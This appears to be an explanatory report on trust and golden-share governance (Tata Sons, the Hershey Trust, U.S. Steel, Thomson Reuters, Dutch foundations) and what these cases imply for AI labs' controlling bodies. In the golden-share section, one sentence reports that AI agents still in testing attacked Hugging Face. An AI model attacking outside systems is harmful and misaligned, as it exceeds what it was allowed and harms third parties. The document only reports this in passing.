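The appeal tribunal reversed this decision in December 2019. It found that the trusts had decided on the morning of the board meeting to remove Mistry, and that their veto made the majority's decisions subordinate to their own. It restored Mistry to his posts and barred Ratan Tata and the trusts' nominees from deciding board matters in advance.

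*Chronicles of Tata-Mistry* (Gaur, 2021) reports that three Supreme Court judges set that order aside on 26 March 2021. Mistry had not asked for his job back, and the appeal tribunal had not dealt with most of the first tribunal's findings. The judges defended the trusts' rights on several grounds. The articles were a contract that the Mistrys had accepted. Cyrus Mistry's father attended the 2000 meeting that introduced the veto, and Mistry himself was a party to the 2014 resolution that added Article 121A. The SP Group had also weakened its case by asking for a similar veto for itself.

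The other grounds depended on what kind of company Tata Sons was. India's stricter governance rules, including the requirement that a third of directors be independent, applied to listed companies and some other public ones, but Tata Sons was private. It ran no business of its own, and charities owned most of it. The judges reasoned that a director nominated by a charitable trust also has a duty to the trust, so consulting the trustees doesn't necessarily mean neglecting the company.

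An AI lab could not rely on much of this reasoning. Anthropic is listed and runs its own business, and a director the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects must exercise independent judgement. Minority shareholders in Delaware would also sue under different law.

The judgment left the SP Group with a large stake that it could not easily sell. The Court declined to set a price for the group's exit, according to Prime Legal's *Article 75 of the Articles of Association is nothing but a provision*.

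### How the trustees divided

Ratan Tata died in October 2024, and two days later the trustees unanimously chose his half-brother Noel Tata to chair the trusts. They were still united in July 2025, when they resolved to keep Tata Sons unlisted and to support a third term for its chairman, N. Chandrasekaran (Mookerji 2026, *Tatas' troubled trusts*).

In September 2025, four trustees outvoted Noel Tata and the industrialist Venu Srinivasan to remove a colleague, Vijay Singh, as one of the trusts' three nominees on the Tata Sons board. Some trustees had complained that the nominees were not sharing information with them, according to Mint's *Tata turmoil*. Nobody took Singh's seat.

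On 8 October the home and finance ministers met Noel Tata and Chandrasekaran to look for a way out, but the conflict got worse. Later that month Noel Tata, Srinivasan and Singh voted Mehli Mistry, one of the four who had removed Singh, out of the two main trusts. (His own dealings with Tata companies had been a target of Cyrus Mistry's petition.)

The alliances then changed. In April 2026 Srinivasan and Singh told the press that they favoured a listing. Mint's *Noel, three SDTT trustees slam Venu, Vijay over listing ‘epiphanies’* reported that by October four of the Dorabji trust's six trustees were accusing the two of a "breach of fiduciary duties". The four included Noel Tata, his son Neville and Darius Khambata, a lawyer who had opposed Noel Tata over Singh's seat a year earlier. At the Ratan Tata trust, Noel Tata's half-brother Jimmy supported the listing and Chandrasekaran, according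 to Business Today's *Jimmy Tata vs Noel Tata* (2026).

Both camps complained to Maharashtra's charity commissioner, a state official who supervises the trusts. In summer 2026 the commissioner's restrictions stopped the Ratan Tata trust from holding trustee meetings. The trust warned that this was holding up about Rs 4 billion of grants (Free Press Journal's *Sir Ratan Tata Trust Seeks Relief From Restrictions*).

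Under a state rule in force since September 2025, trustees must agree unanimously to reappoint a colleague if the trust deed sets no term of office, according to The New Indian Express' *Mistry questions eligibility of Tata trustees*. This could let one trustee in a divided trust end another's tenure. Mehli Mistry is using the rule to challenge reappointments at one of the smaller trusts.

### The central bank's order to list

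The trustees could not put off deciding whether to list Tata Sons, because the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, had set a deadline. Since 2021 it has sorted finance companies into layers by size and importance, and those in the upper layer must list within three years. Tata Sons counts as a finance company because its business is to hold investments, and the central bank put it in the upper layer in September 2022.

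Tata Sons tried to leave the system by repaying its debts and applying in March 2024 to give up its registration. It was still waiting for an answer when the listing deadline passed on 30 September 2025. The central bank refused the application on 11 September 2026 and repeated the order to list in a letter on 16 November, according to Panda's *RBI reiterates listing mandate for Tata Sons, seeks compliance with norms*. Companies with assets of at least Rs 1 trillion now belong in the upper layer, and Tata Sons has about twice that.

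Potdar (2026) argues in *RBI has already answered its own listing question* that the listing rule doesn't serve its purpose. The central bank's powers over these companies exist to protect their lenders, but in his view listing changes only who owns the company. The central bank can already demand any information it wants, and it exempts government-owned companies. The criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't exempt the trusts from the rule.

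Potdar points out that a company can leave the upper layer by restructuring. On 28 September, Noel Tata's side proposed that Tata Sons do this by absorbing two subsidiaries, so that it would count as an operating company. The board later rejected the plan as unworkable. Chandrasekaran argued that it would leave Tata Sons less able to fund the other companies.

The SP Group wants Tata Sons to list because the group needs cash to reduce its debts, and listed shares are easier to sell or borrow against. Meanwhile, it has asked Tata Sons to buy back Rs 250 billion (a little under $3 billion) of the group's stake. All the Tata Sons directors agreed on 30 November to help the group sell. Mookerji, in *Tata Sons board backs listing; Noel opposes resolution in marathon meeting*, understood that the board had cleared the buyback, but ETV Bharat's *Tata Sons Board Sets IPO Plan In Motion* (2026) reported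 that it had passed no resolution.

Tata Sons could list without the trusts losing their majority. It could increase its number of shares by about 65% before the trusts' stake fell from 66% to the 40% they need to nominate directors. Listing is a greater risk to their veto, because the stricter governance rules would then apply and the trusts could no longer rely on the company's private status as they did in 2021.

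### Two nominees and a casting vote

On 17 September 2026 the board of Tata Sons voted on a new five-year term for Chandrasekaran, who had written a month earlier that he would not seek one. Four directors, including Srinivasan, voted in favour, Noel Tata voted against, and Chandrasekaran abstained. Because the trusts' two nominees had split, Harish Manwani, who was chairing the meeting, used a casting vote (NDTV Profit's *Tata Sons Approves Listing Proposal To RBI*). On 30 November Chandrasekaran used a casting vote in the same way to approve a listing plan, with five directors in favour and Noel Tata against.

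Article 121 gives the chairman a casting vote when votes are equal, but the full board was not tied on either occasion. Tata Sons argues that the casting vote also applies to a tie between the nominees, since otherwise their disagreement could paralyse the company. The trusts answer that one nominee out of two is not a majority, so the resolutions failed. Business Standard's *Tata Sons power tussle* consulted a lawyer who thought the trusts' reading better fitted the clause's protective purpose.

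If the trusts are right, either nominee can veto any majority decision of the board, including decisions to provide the money that Air India and other Tata companies need. Neither would have this veto if Singh had kept his seat, which he lost in 2025 in a vote that went against Noel Tata. Singh supports the listing, so he and Srinivasan would presumably have outvoted Noel Tata two to one, and the board would have needed no casting vote.

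The Dorabji trust and a smaller trust sued in the Bombay High Court on 26 November. The court let the board meeting go ahead but made the board's decisions subject to the outcome of the case. The next hearing is on 21 January 2027 (Khaleej Times' *Tata Sons board clears IPO roadmap ahead of December 11 RBI deadline* (2026)).

Tata Sons also needs a shareholder meeting to become a public company and to confirm Chandrasekaran's new term. Indian law requires a three-quarters majority for the first, so the Dorabji trust could block it alone with its 27.98%. However, under Article 86 the meeting has no quorum without a joint representative of the two main trusts, and the restrictions on the Ratan Tata trust prevent it from helping to choose one. The article was meant to stop shareholders from acting without the trusts, but in early December 2026 it was also stopping the trusts from using their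 two-thirds of the votes. The same restrictions presumably prevent the two trusts from replacing Srinivasan, which they also have to do jointly.

### What could happen at an AI lab

Both AI labs depend on a small group of people agreeing, though neither has a holding company like Tata Sons. Anthropic's trust had four trustees in late October 2026 and could have split two to two. The trust agreement isn't public, so how the trust would break a tie is unknown. At Tata, the board's chairman claimed the deciding vote. A split at Anthropic that left the trust's fourth board seat empty would help the founders. A lab could reduce this risk with an odd number of trustees, a deadline for filling vacancies, and a tie-breaking rule that gives management no say.

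Tata Sons' articles survived more than four years of litigation by a minority shareholder, but they did not protect the company from a central bank that classified companies by size. AI labs are also exposed to rules that other bodies can change. Anthropic, for example, relies on Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies to keep a co-founder on its nominating committee, which can contest one of the trust's four seats. If Nasdaq withdrew the exemption, Anthropic would have to change that committee, even though the trust's powers would stay the same.

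## What happened when the Hershey Trust tried to sell its company?

In July 2002 the trustees who controlled the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell it so that the school their trust funds would no longer depend on one company. They gave up within eight weeks, after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them. The trust still controls Hershey.

### The school, the trust and the shares

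Milton and Catherine Hershey founded a boarding school for orphan boys in 1909 and set up a charitable trust to pay for it. After Catherine's death, Milton gave the trust nearly everything he owned, including control of the chocolate company. The school now admits girls as well as boys and selects students based on need.

The trustee is a firm called Hershey Trust Company, whose directors also govern the school. Milton Hershey left the firm's shares to the trust in his will, so the trust owns its own trustee, and no outside shareholder can replace the directors.

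The Hershey Company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026) puts the trust's holding at 28.0% of the capital and 79.0% of the votes. Nearly all of the holding is Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Three of the eleven members of Hershey's board, including the chair, are directors of the trust company. Hershey needs the trust's approval to issue shares that would end the trust's voting majority.

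The trust deed does not oblige the trustees to keep any Hershey shares. It gives them full power over investments, whereas the Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter forbids the sale of its controlling shares. The trustees could sell a large part of the holding without losing control. Under Hershey's charter, the Class B shares keep their extra votes as long as the trust owns more than half of them and at least 15% of all Hershey shares. With exactly 15%, all in Class B, the trust would have about 64% of the votes. It could therefore sell 46% of its present stake and still win an ordinary vote. The shares sold would be worth about $4.8 billion at the end-2025 share price.

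### Eight weeks in 2002

At the end of July 2002, the trust held $5.8 billion, 57% of it in Hershey shares. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) write in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* that the collapse of technology shares and the Enron scandal had alarmed the trustees. According to press reports they cite, the attorney general's office had urged the trustees in December 2001 to diversify, but had not recommended selling the company.

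On 25 July, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the trust's plan to sell. Hershey's chief executive, Richard Lenny, told employees about it the same morning and said publicly that he disagreed with it. He had offered the trustees other ways to diversify, but they had already rejected a plan for the company to buy back some of their shares.

Opposition in the town of Hershey grew quickly. Residents held a rally and put up yard signs, six former trustees spoke out, and the school's alumni association asked the attorney general to remove the trust's leaders. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was the Republican candidate for governor that autumn. Both he and his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, publicly opposed the sale.

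Fisher met several trustees on 6 August, but they decided the next day to continue pursuing a sale. On 12 August he asked the Orphans' Court, the local court that supervises trusts, to make any sale subject to its approval. On 23 August he asked it to bar the trustees from committing to a sale in the meantime. Judge Warren Morgan held a hearing on 3 September and granted the injunction the next day.

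The trustees appealed and kept collecting bids. The chewing-gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion in cash and stock, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion, or about $75 a share. On 17 September the 17 trustees argued for ten hours at a hotel in Valley Forge. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. Shortly before midnight the trustees announced that they had voted ten to seven to reject every bid.

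Fisher announced in November that ten trustees would step down, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Four people from central Pennsylvania joined the board. By then Fisher had lost the election. His campaign's television advertisements had claimed that he saved more than 6,000 jobs.

### Whose interests the trustees had to serve

Fisher's lawyers argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits through the charity's purpose, in this case the school, and has no claim to the local jobs that the trust's investments happen to support.

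Morgan sided with Fisher for the time being. He wrote in his opinion, which is attached to the appeal ruling *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002), that the attorney general may ask whether a trustee's decision is "inimical to the public interest", even if the trust deed permits it. He expected that a buyer who had paid a premium would cut jobs and close plants to recover the money. He also questioned why the trustees wanted to sell everything when they could sell some shares and keep control.

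Morgan saw no financial need for the sale either. The trustees' own consultant admitted he had never known the school to be short of money. Pennsylvania had traditionally not required trustees to diversify, and when it began to do so in 1999, it exempted existing trusts. That same year, the trustees told Morgan's court that the trust had built up more income than the school could use, about $750 million, and asked to spend some of it on an institute to study the problems of needy children. The court refused because the founders had not intended such an institute. Three years later, the surplus counted against the trustees' plan to protect the school's money by selling the company.

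The appeal court upheld the injunction by four votes to one on 18 September, the morning after the trustees had given up. The majority asked only whether Morgan had apparently reasonable grounds for the injunction. It left open whether an attorney general can block an otherwise lawful sale, and because the trustees had abandoned the sale, the courts did not have to settle that question. Judge Pellegrini dissented because he thought the attorney general could enforce the founders' wishes but could not pursue aims outside the trust, which would in effect make the attorney general a co-trustee of every charity in the state.

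Pennsylvania's legislature settled much of the dispute. Fisher's office had begun drafting a bill in August, and the governor signed it on 6 November. Trustees of a charitable trust must now consider an important local employer's effect on the community when making investment decisions. Justia's *2021 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2021) reproduces a further rule for any charitable trust that has most of its beneficiaries at a main location in Pennsylvania and voting control of a listed company that its founder gave it. Such a trust must notify the attorney general at least 60 days before completing any deal that would end its control.

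According to Klick and Sitkoff, if the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary, either to keep the company viable and prevent a serious loss of trust assets, or to avoid damage to the charitable purpose. A wish for a safer portfolio would hardly meet that test. The trustees can sell shares without involving the attorney general as long as they keep voting control, but their share of the company's capital has fallen only from 32% in 2002 to 28%.

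### What investors thought control was costing

Klick and Sitkoff used the failed sale to measure what the trust's control cost. They carried out an event study, which estimates how a share would normally have moved on a given day and attributes the rest of the movement to the news. They call that remainder the abnormal return. These are the actual closing prices around the main events:

| Date in 2002 | News | Closing price | Change on the day |
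|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | None yet | $62.50 | |
| 25 July | Newspaper reports the plan to sell | $78.30 | +25.3% |
| 8 August | Trustees have decided to continue | $74.09 | +3.1% |
| 4 September | Judge grants the injunction | $72.51 | −4.1% |
| 17 September | Trustees meet to consider the bids | $73.81 | |
| 18 September | Trustees have rejected all bids | $65.00 | −11.9% |

The abnormal returns were more than 25% on the news of the sale and almost −12% on its cancellation, so hardly any of either movement was due to the wider market. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trust bore roughly $850 million of this, about 15% of its value, and the other shareholders bore about $1.85 billion. The fall in the share price on 18 September accounts for only about $1.2 billion, based on the number of shares implied by Wrigley's bid. The $2.7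 billion estimate presumably includes value the shares had lost earlier, as opposition to the sale grew.

Klick and Sitkoff infer that the trustees had controlled Hershey badly. If the trustees had already been using their votes to make managers maximize profits, the prospect of a new owner should not have raised the company's value by a quarter. The trust's dependence on Hershey had also made managers cautious. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor was so worried about the price of cocoa that he rationed the company's products and built silos for cocoa beans instead of expanding to meet demand.

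### Objections to the $2.7 billion

A share price usually jumps when a takeover looks likely, even if the company is well run, because a buyer may save money by combining two businesses or may pay too much. Klick and Sitkoff answer that the reason for the jump makes no difference to the trust, which could have had the money either way. That is right for the school, but they also treat the $2.7 billion as a sign of a loss to society, and that claim depends heavily on the reason. Hershey's shareholders would have gained at the expense of Wrigley's shareholders if Wrigley was overpaying, and partly at the expense of workers if it planned to dismiss them.

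People in the town also valued the company for more than its share price. August Memmi, a supervisor of the local township, told Florida Trend's *Business Beat*, "If Hershey goes away, we lose that identity." Klick and Sitkoff give a rough idea of what protecting that identity cost. The trust's $850 million comes to about $67,000 for each resident of Hershey. The trust's money was meant for poor children, whether or not they came from the town.

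It is less clear that blocking the sale cost the children much. In 2005 the trust had $8.8 billion, but the school had no more pupils than in 1963. The trust was not spending the money it already had, so it might not have spent another $850 million on them. This also suggests that the trustees were not making good use of the wealth that control had brought.

Hershey has since split each share in two, so Wrigley's offer of $89 a share corresponds to $44.50 today, and the shares closed 2025 at $181.98. That is growth of about 6% a year before dividends, which a diversified portfolio could plausibly have matched with less risk, so the later share price does not settle whether the trust should have sold. Klick and Sitkoff tested their results in several ways because they had only one company to study, but they still cannot show what charitable control costs in general.

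Keeping control did not save all the jobs either. In 2007 Hershey announced layoffs, plant closures in the United States and a new factory in Mexico. The chief executive resigned soon afterwards, and the trust replaced several directors. Wrigley had promised to keep the local factories open, but nobody can know whether it would have done so, and its rival Mars bought Wrigley in 2008.

Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* accepts that a trustee could reasonably have voted for or against the sale, and points out that Milton Hershey considered selling the company more than once. It criticizes only the attorney general and the courts, which it says reversed the basic principles of trust law. That criticism seems fair, since Attorney General Fisher conceded that the trust was imprudently undiversified and that diversifying would be desirable.

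### Mondelez and the trustees' conduct

The next serious bidder was the snack company Mondelez. Hershey had tried to buy Cadbury in 2010, but Kraft outbid it and later put much of Cadbury into Mondelez, according to Econlib. In June 2016 Mondelez offered about $23 billion for Hershey. Hershey's board refused, and Mondelez gave up at the end of August. Mondelez approached Hershey again in December 2024, but the trust reportedly rejected its preliminary offer as too low. That leaves open a sale at a higher price, though the trustees would then have to satisfy the 2002 law.

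Meanwhile, the trustees faced repeated complaints about how they ran the charity. In July 2002, when Fisher came out against the sale, he also announced an agreement with them over alleged conflicts of interest. A 2003 modification essentially rescinded that agreement, according to the court opinion on FindLaw. The alumni association sued to restore the original terms, and an appeal court voted four to three to let the case proceed. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Alumni Denied Right to Challenge School* (2007) reported that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court had unanimously overturned that decision because the association had no legal right to challenge the trustees.

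Critics later attacked the trustees' pay and their spending, including about $12 million for a golf course. In 2011 an ousted president of the trust company told a court of serious financial irregularities. A 2013 settlement with the attorney general's office tightened the trust's rules on conflicts of interest, pay and property purchases. A second settlement, in July 2016, limited trustees to ten years in office and required several long-serving members to leave. Mondelez was still interested in buying Hershey at the time, so it had to deal with a controlling body whose membership was about to change.

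### Control on behalf of a town

In Eldar and Ørberg's terms, the Hershey Trust holds its company for income. In 2002 its trustees decided that control no longer served that purpose well, but a public official kept them in control because of the effect a sale would have on jobs and on one town. The trust deed did not direct the trustees to protect either. The school's finances gave no reason to block a sale, except that the school already had enough money.

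The Hershey trustees need shares to keep their votes, so they cannot fully diversify without giving up control. Neither AI lab's controlling body is likely to face this dilemma, since neither needs a financial stake to choose directors. But the OpenAI Foundation also answers to elected attorneys general, who may care about jobs and tax revenue in their states as well as the foundation's mission.

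The Hershey trustees personally had no shares at stake, and investors strongly supported them. They still gave way to the town and the attorney general before the appeal court had ruled. Trustees who wanted to hold back a dangerous AI model might have to withstand similar pressure while investors opposed them too.

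## What can a golden share block, and would one suit an AI lab?

A golden share lets its holder block the decisions listed in its terms, such as a takeover, a plant closure or a change to the company's charter. An AI lab could use one to prevent a sale or protect its mission, but it would be a poor tool for controlling how the lab tests and releases models, because a veto cannot make managers do their jobs well.

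### How one share can outweigh the rest

A golden share is a single share in its own class, whose holder must consent to certain decisions listed in the company's charter. It need not carry a dividend or an ordinary vote. The list needs protection, because shareholders could otherwise vote to delete it or merge the company into a new one whose charter lacks it. The charter of U.S. Steel, quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, prevents both by barring the company from taking a listed step "either directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise" unless the holder agrees.

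A veto works even when the board is hostile or has empty seats, but its holder has to wait for the company to propose something the veto covers. Someone who appoints directors can influence everything the board does, as long as the directors stay loyal. Anthropic's Class T share lets the trust appoint directors but gives it no veto of its own. OpenAI's Class N share also mainly gives its holder the power to appoint directors, though the 2025 memorandum adds vetoes over a sale or a change of mission.

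### British privatisations and the European Court

Britain made golden shares popular in the 1980s, when it sold state companies but wanted to keep some of them out of foreign or unsuitable hands. The terms often stopped any one investor from holding more than 15% of the votes. The government did not always enforce these terms. It let BP buy the oil company Britoil in 1988, and the next year it gave up its golden share in Jaguar early so that Ford could buy the carmaker.

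The UK government still holds special shares in BAE Systems, a defence company, and Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines and submarine reactors. Both shares limit foreign ownership. The government obtained another in Royal Mail when a Czech-owned group bought the postal company's parent in 2025. Royal Mail now needs the government's approval to move its headquarters or tax residence abroad.

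Within the European Union, golden shares can conflict with the free movement of capital because they discourage investors from other member states. The European Court of Justice ruled on three such cases in June 2002. Portugal lost because its laws capped foreign holdings in some privatised companies and required a minister's permission for large stakes. France lost over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, where a minister had to approve any holding above 10%, 20% or a third. The court accepted that France had a good reason to protect its oil supply, but ruled against it because investors had no way to know when the minister would refuse.

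Belgium won its case over golden shares in two gas companies. The shares let a minister oppose the sale or changed use of pipelines and other strategic assets, and certain management decisions that went against national energy policy. The companies could act without prior approval. The minister had a strict deadline for objecting and had to give reasons, which a court could review.

Under these rulings, a government must have a serious public interest, such as energy security, to justify a golden share, and may not discriminate against foreigners. Its powers must go no further than that interest requires, and investors must be able to find out the criteria beforehand and challenge a refusal in court. In 2003 the court also ruled against Britain's golden share in the airports operator BAA, which capped holdings at 15%. The court held that the cap came from the state, rejecting Britain's argument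 that it was ordinary company law. Britain gave up the share, and a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006.

These rulings do not bind the American government or private holders of special shares, but they offer a sensible standard for drafting such shares. A veto over the transfer of a lab's most capable models would resemble the Belgian share, since it concerns a known asset and a known danger, while a veto over anyone who buys 15% of the lab would be closer to the shares that failed in court.

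### China's 1% stakes

Chinese "special management shares" combine a board seat with a tiny stake, usually about 1% of a subsidiary that holds an internet service's licences. Foreign investors in the parent company may barely notice it. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a Beijing unit of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and named one of the unit's three directors. Another bought 1% of the main operating company of Weibo, a social network. Weibo has told investors that this shareholder appoints one of three directors and can veto certain decisions on content and future financing. A state fund bought a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023.

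Company filings describe the rights but not how the directors have used them. Their effect would also be hard to isolate, because Chinese regulators can already order a platform to remove content. The board seat probably matters most because officials can learn about decisions and discuss them before they are made. That makes the Chinese share, despite its small size, less like a pure veto and more like a permanent government presence inside the company.

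### The US government's share in U.S. Steel

The United States had hardly used golden shares before June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for about $14 billion. President Trump approved the deal on condition that the government get one Class G preferred share. While Trump is president, he or someone he designates must agree in writing to each listed decision (S&P Global, 2025). At other times, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold this consent right.

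The reporter Marc Levy, S&P Global and Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) set out the main items. U.S. Steel needs consent to:

- change its name or move its headquarters
- move production or jobs out of the United States
- close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois before June 2027, or any other plant before June 2035, apart from temporary idling
- cut employees' base salaries at any time up to the end of 2030
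- reduce or delay about $11 billion of promised investment
- buy competing businesses in the United States
- make certain changes to where it gets its steel and raw materials

David McCall, the president of the steelworkers' union, objected that Trump had assumed "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". Lawyers who spoke to S&P Global thought the terms were less unusual. American officials who review foreign takeovers often ask for commitments about location, supply and an approved director. Putting those commitments in a share and naming the president were new.

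In early September 2025 U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant that operations would stop in November, though it would go on paying them. Fortune (2025) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the chief executive, David Burritt, and told him that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days, although it might have argued that a plant whose workers were all still being paid was not closed.

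The White House said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Transport Topics (2025). In CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, Burritt later denied that Trump had vetoed anything and attributed the restart of a blast furnace at the plant to demand. He accepted that he would need approval to close a plant. Both accounts can be true, since Trump would not have needed to veto the decision if the threat had already stopped it.

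In June 2026 a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had used the share in its first year, and he answered, "A little bit" (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*). He described the approach as "noses in, fingers out", meaning that officials talk to the company about planned cuts but leave it to run the business.

The share also carries the right to appoint one director. Trump used that right in November 2025 to seat a Commerce Department lawyer, in his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*. Two months earlier, the government got its way over Granite City with a phone call about the veto.

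U.S. Steel is a limited guide to a listed AI lab. Nippon owns all of it, so it has no public shareholders who might sue or sell when a president overrules management. The list of decisions its golden share can block is also suited to steelmaking, where the government wants to keep visible things such as plants and jobs in place.

### The Thomson Reuters Founders Share

The closest private example is the news company Reuters, which created a special share to protect its independence when it listed in 1984. A version of that share remained after the Canadian company Thomson bought Reuters in 2008. The Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company holds it. Its directors, known as trustees, have a duty to protect the Trust Principles, which commit the business to integrity, independence and freedom from bias.

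The Founders Share's voting power is normally inactive. According to Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it becomes active when someone the guardians have not approved acquires 15% of the voting shares or tries to gain control of 30%. The share then carries enough votes, alone or combined with approved shareholders' votes, to cancel the acquirer's votes or to form whatever majority a resolution needs. A meeting that considers such a resolution has no quorum unless the Founders Share Company attends, much like the rule that protects the trusts at Tata Sons.

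Some vetoes apply at all times. Thomson Reuters needs the guardians' written consent to sell the Reuters news business to an outsider, make certain changes to its share capital, or alter the terms of the golden share.

In March 2026 the Founders Share Company had fifteen directors from six continents, who can each serve for up to nine years. A committee nominates them. The European Court of Human Rights is consulted on two of the committee's members, who have historically been judges at the court, and the company has one representative on the committee. Outsiders have less say in choosing the members of either AI lab's controlling body.

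The trustees appear to have used the share's power once, in a conversation with Rupert Murdoch, the newspaper owner, who had built up more than 15% of Reuters around the time it listed. They told him to sell down to the limit or they would sell the shares for him, and he sold. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen told this story to a former Reuters correspondent in The Baron's *Principles and power* while chairman of the trustees. His account is second-hand, from his predecessor.

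Thomson's offer was the harder test. One principle is that Reuters shall never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction", and the Thomson family would own 53% of the merged company, as The New York Sun's *Thomson Wins Approval for $17.6B Takeover of Reuters* reported. The trustees approved the offer anyway. Ellemann-Jensen explained that another principle required Reuters to keep its leading position, which it no longer had the money to do. The family's investment company, Woodbridge, promised to support the principles and became an approved shareholder.

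"We could have said no," Ellemann-Jensen said, but he thought Reuters would then have kept declining. He may have been right, but the guardians still gave up the protection they most obviously existed to provide, because the company needed a richer owner. A correspondent named Ure defended the sale in The Baron's *Trust Principles chief* (2013). He compared the guardians' powers to nuclear weapons, which are best left unused, and thought a healthy business would protect the principles better.

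The share has given the trustees little control over daily journalism. They had long debated whether Breakingviews, Reuters' opinion service, was compatible with freedom from bias, and had reached no conclusion. Ellemann-Jensen did not want the trustees to act as an ombudsman for a company of 60,000 people.

### Proposals for AI companies

The best-known proposals of 2026 would give the American public a stake in AI companies, but none is a golden share in the strict sense. OpenAI suggested that it and other leading American labs each put 5% of their equity into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends to residents. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that the talks were at an early stage and that the plan might need an act of Congress, but it mentioned no veto.

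Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further by imposing a one-time 50% tax on the labs' stock, payable in shares, and the fund that received them would have votes and board representation, according to Fortune (2026). Half of Anthropic's Class A shares would carry only about 25% of the general vote, because the founders' Class F share keeps 50.1%. They would carry no vote on the trust's four directors, so the fund could get real power over the board only if the law also changed Anthropic's charter. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) likewise proposes paying the government in existing classes of share rather than a special one.

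Critics object to these plans for several reasons. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, called the Sanders proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that state ownership of important technology companies leads to stagnation and cronyism, though it uses "golden share" loosely for any partial stake. An analyst quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports* expects other countries to demand similar arrangements before they let American labs sell there.

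*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) raises the most serious objection on safety grounds, which is that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest when it decided whether to limit a model's release. A share with a veto and no economic value would avoid that conflict, but it would still let a president bargain with a lab over matters unrelated to safety.

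The government may not need a golden share to restrict an AI lab. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models under a government order, Business Standard reported. The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic at the end of the month.

### What a lab could put on the list

A golden share would suit decisions that are rare, require a formal legal step and are hard to reverse. The clearest case is a sale of the company. Others are a change to its stated mission, a move abroad or the transfer of its most capable models to another owner.

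Anthropic's trust can stop a merger only through its directors. If the director in the designated seat sided with the founders, the trust might be unable to prevent a sale. A veto attached to the Class T share would let the trust block a sale directly, even with a seat vacant. The veto would not help if the trustees themselves favoured the sale, as the Reuters trustees did.

OpenAI's Foundation can already veto a sale, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board, which would propose the deal. A golden share would add protection only if somebody else held it. A body chosen partly by outsiders, like the Founders Share Company, would be a better holder than a government that also buys the lab's products or hopes to profit from its shares.

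A golden share is poorly suited to controlling model releases. A charter could require the holder's consent to release any model above some level of capability, but the holder would then need staff, test results and access to the models every few months, whereas the Reuters guardians have to meet only twice a year. OpenAI's safety committee can already halt a release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a veto on releases would not have covered them. A veto also comes too late for many of the choices that make a model safe, such as how much computing power to devote to safety research or whether to investigate a strange result.

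The guardians rely on a contract to make Thomson Reuters act. Under a 2020 agreement, Reuters must put all the licence fees from its large news contract with the London Stock Exchange Group back into the news business, and the guardians must approve any change that would reduce the annual fee. A lab could make a similar promise to fund safety research or admit outside evaluators, and give the holder of a golden share the right to enforce it.

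## How do Dutch protective foundations stop a takeover?

A Dutch protective foundation stops a takeover by taking up new shares that carry about as many votes as all the company's existing shares. This roughly halves the bidder's share of the votes. The foundation gives the new shares up once the threat has passed. It has no votes until it takes up the shares, unlike the Danish foundations, which control their companies permanently.

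### From the option to the cancellation

The company sets up the foundation, usually before listing, and picks its first board. A Dutch foundation has no members or shareholders, so a bidder cannot buy it. Board members often choose their own successors and answer to nobody, although a court can remove them in limited circumstances (Chazen and Werdmuller, 2015, *The Dutch Poison Pill*). Most boards include former chief executives of large Dutch companies, along with law professors or corporate lawyers.

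The company then grants the foundation a call option, which is a right to buy newly issued preference shares at a set price. Preference shares pay a fixed dividend but give no claim on the company's growth. They are worth very little as an investment, but each carries a vote. Shareholders have to authorise them, but the founding owners can do this before the public buys any shares.

The foundation alone decides when to use the option. It may do so if it thinks the company is threatened by a hostile bidder or by an activist shareholder, an investor who buys a stake to change the company's board or strategy. It has to pay only a quarter of the shares' nominal (face) value, and that value can be as low as one cent per share. A bank usually lends it the money, and the fixed dividend covers the cost of the loan. For example, the foundation of the Dutch bank Van Lanschot Kempen has a funding agreement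 with ING.

Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary shares and a bidder has bought 600 of them. The foundation takes up 1,000 preference shares with one vote each:

| Holder | Votes before | Share before | Votes after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder | 600 | 60% | 600 | 30% |
| Other shareholders | 400 | 40% | 400 | 20% |
| Foundation | 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 50% |

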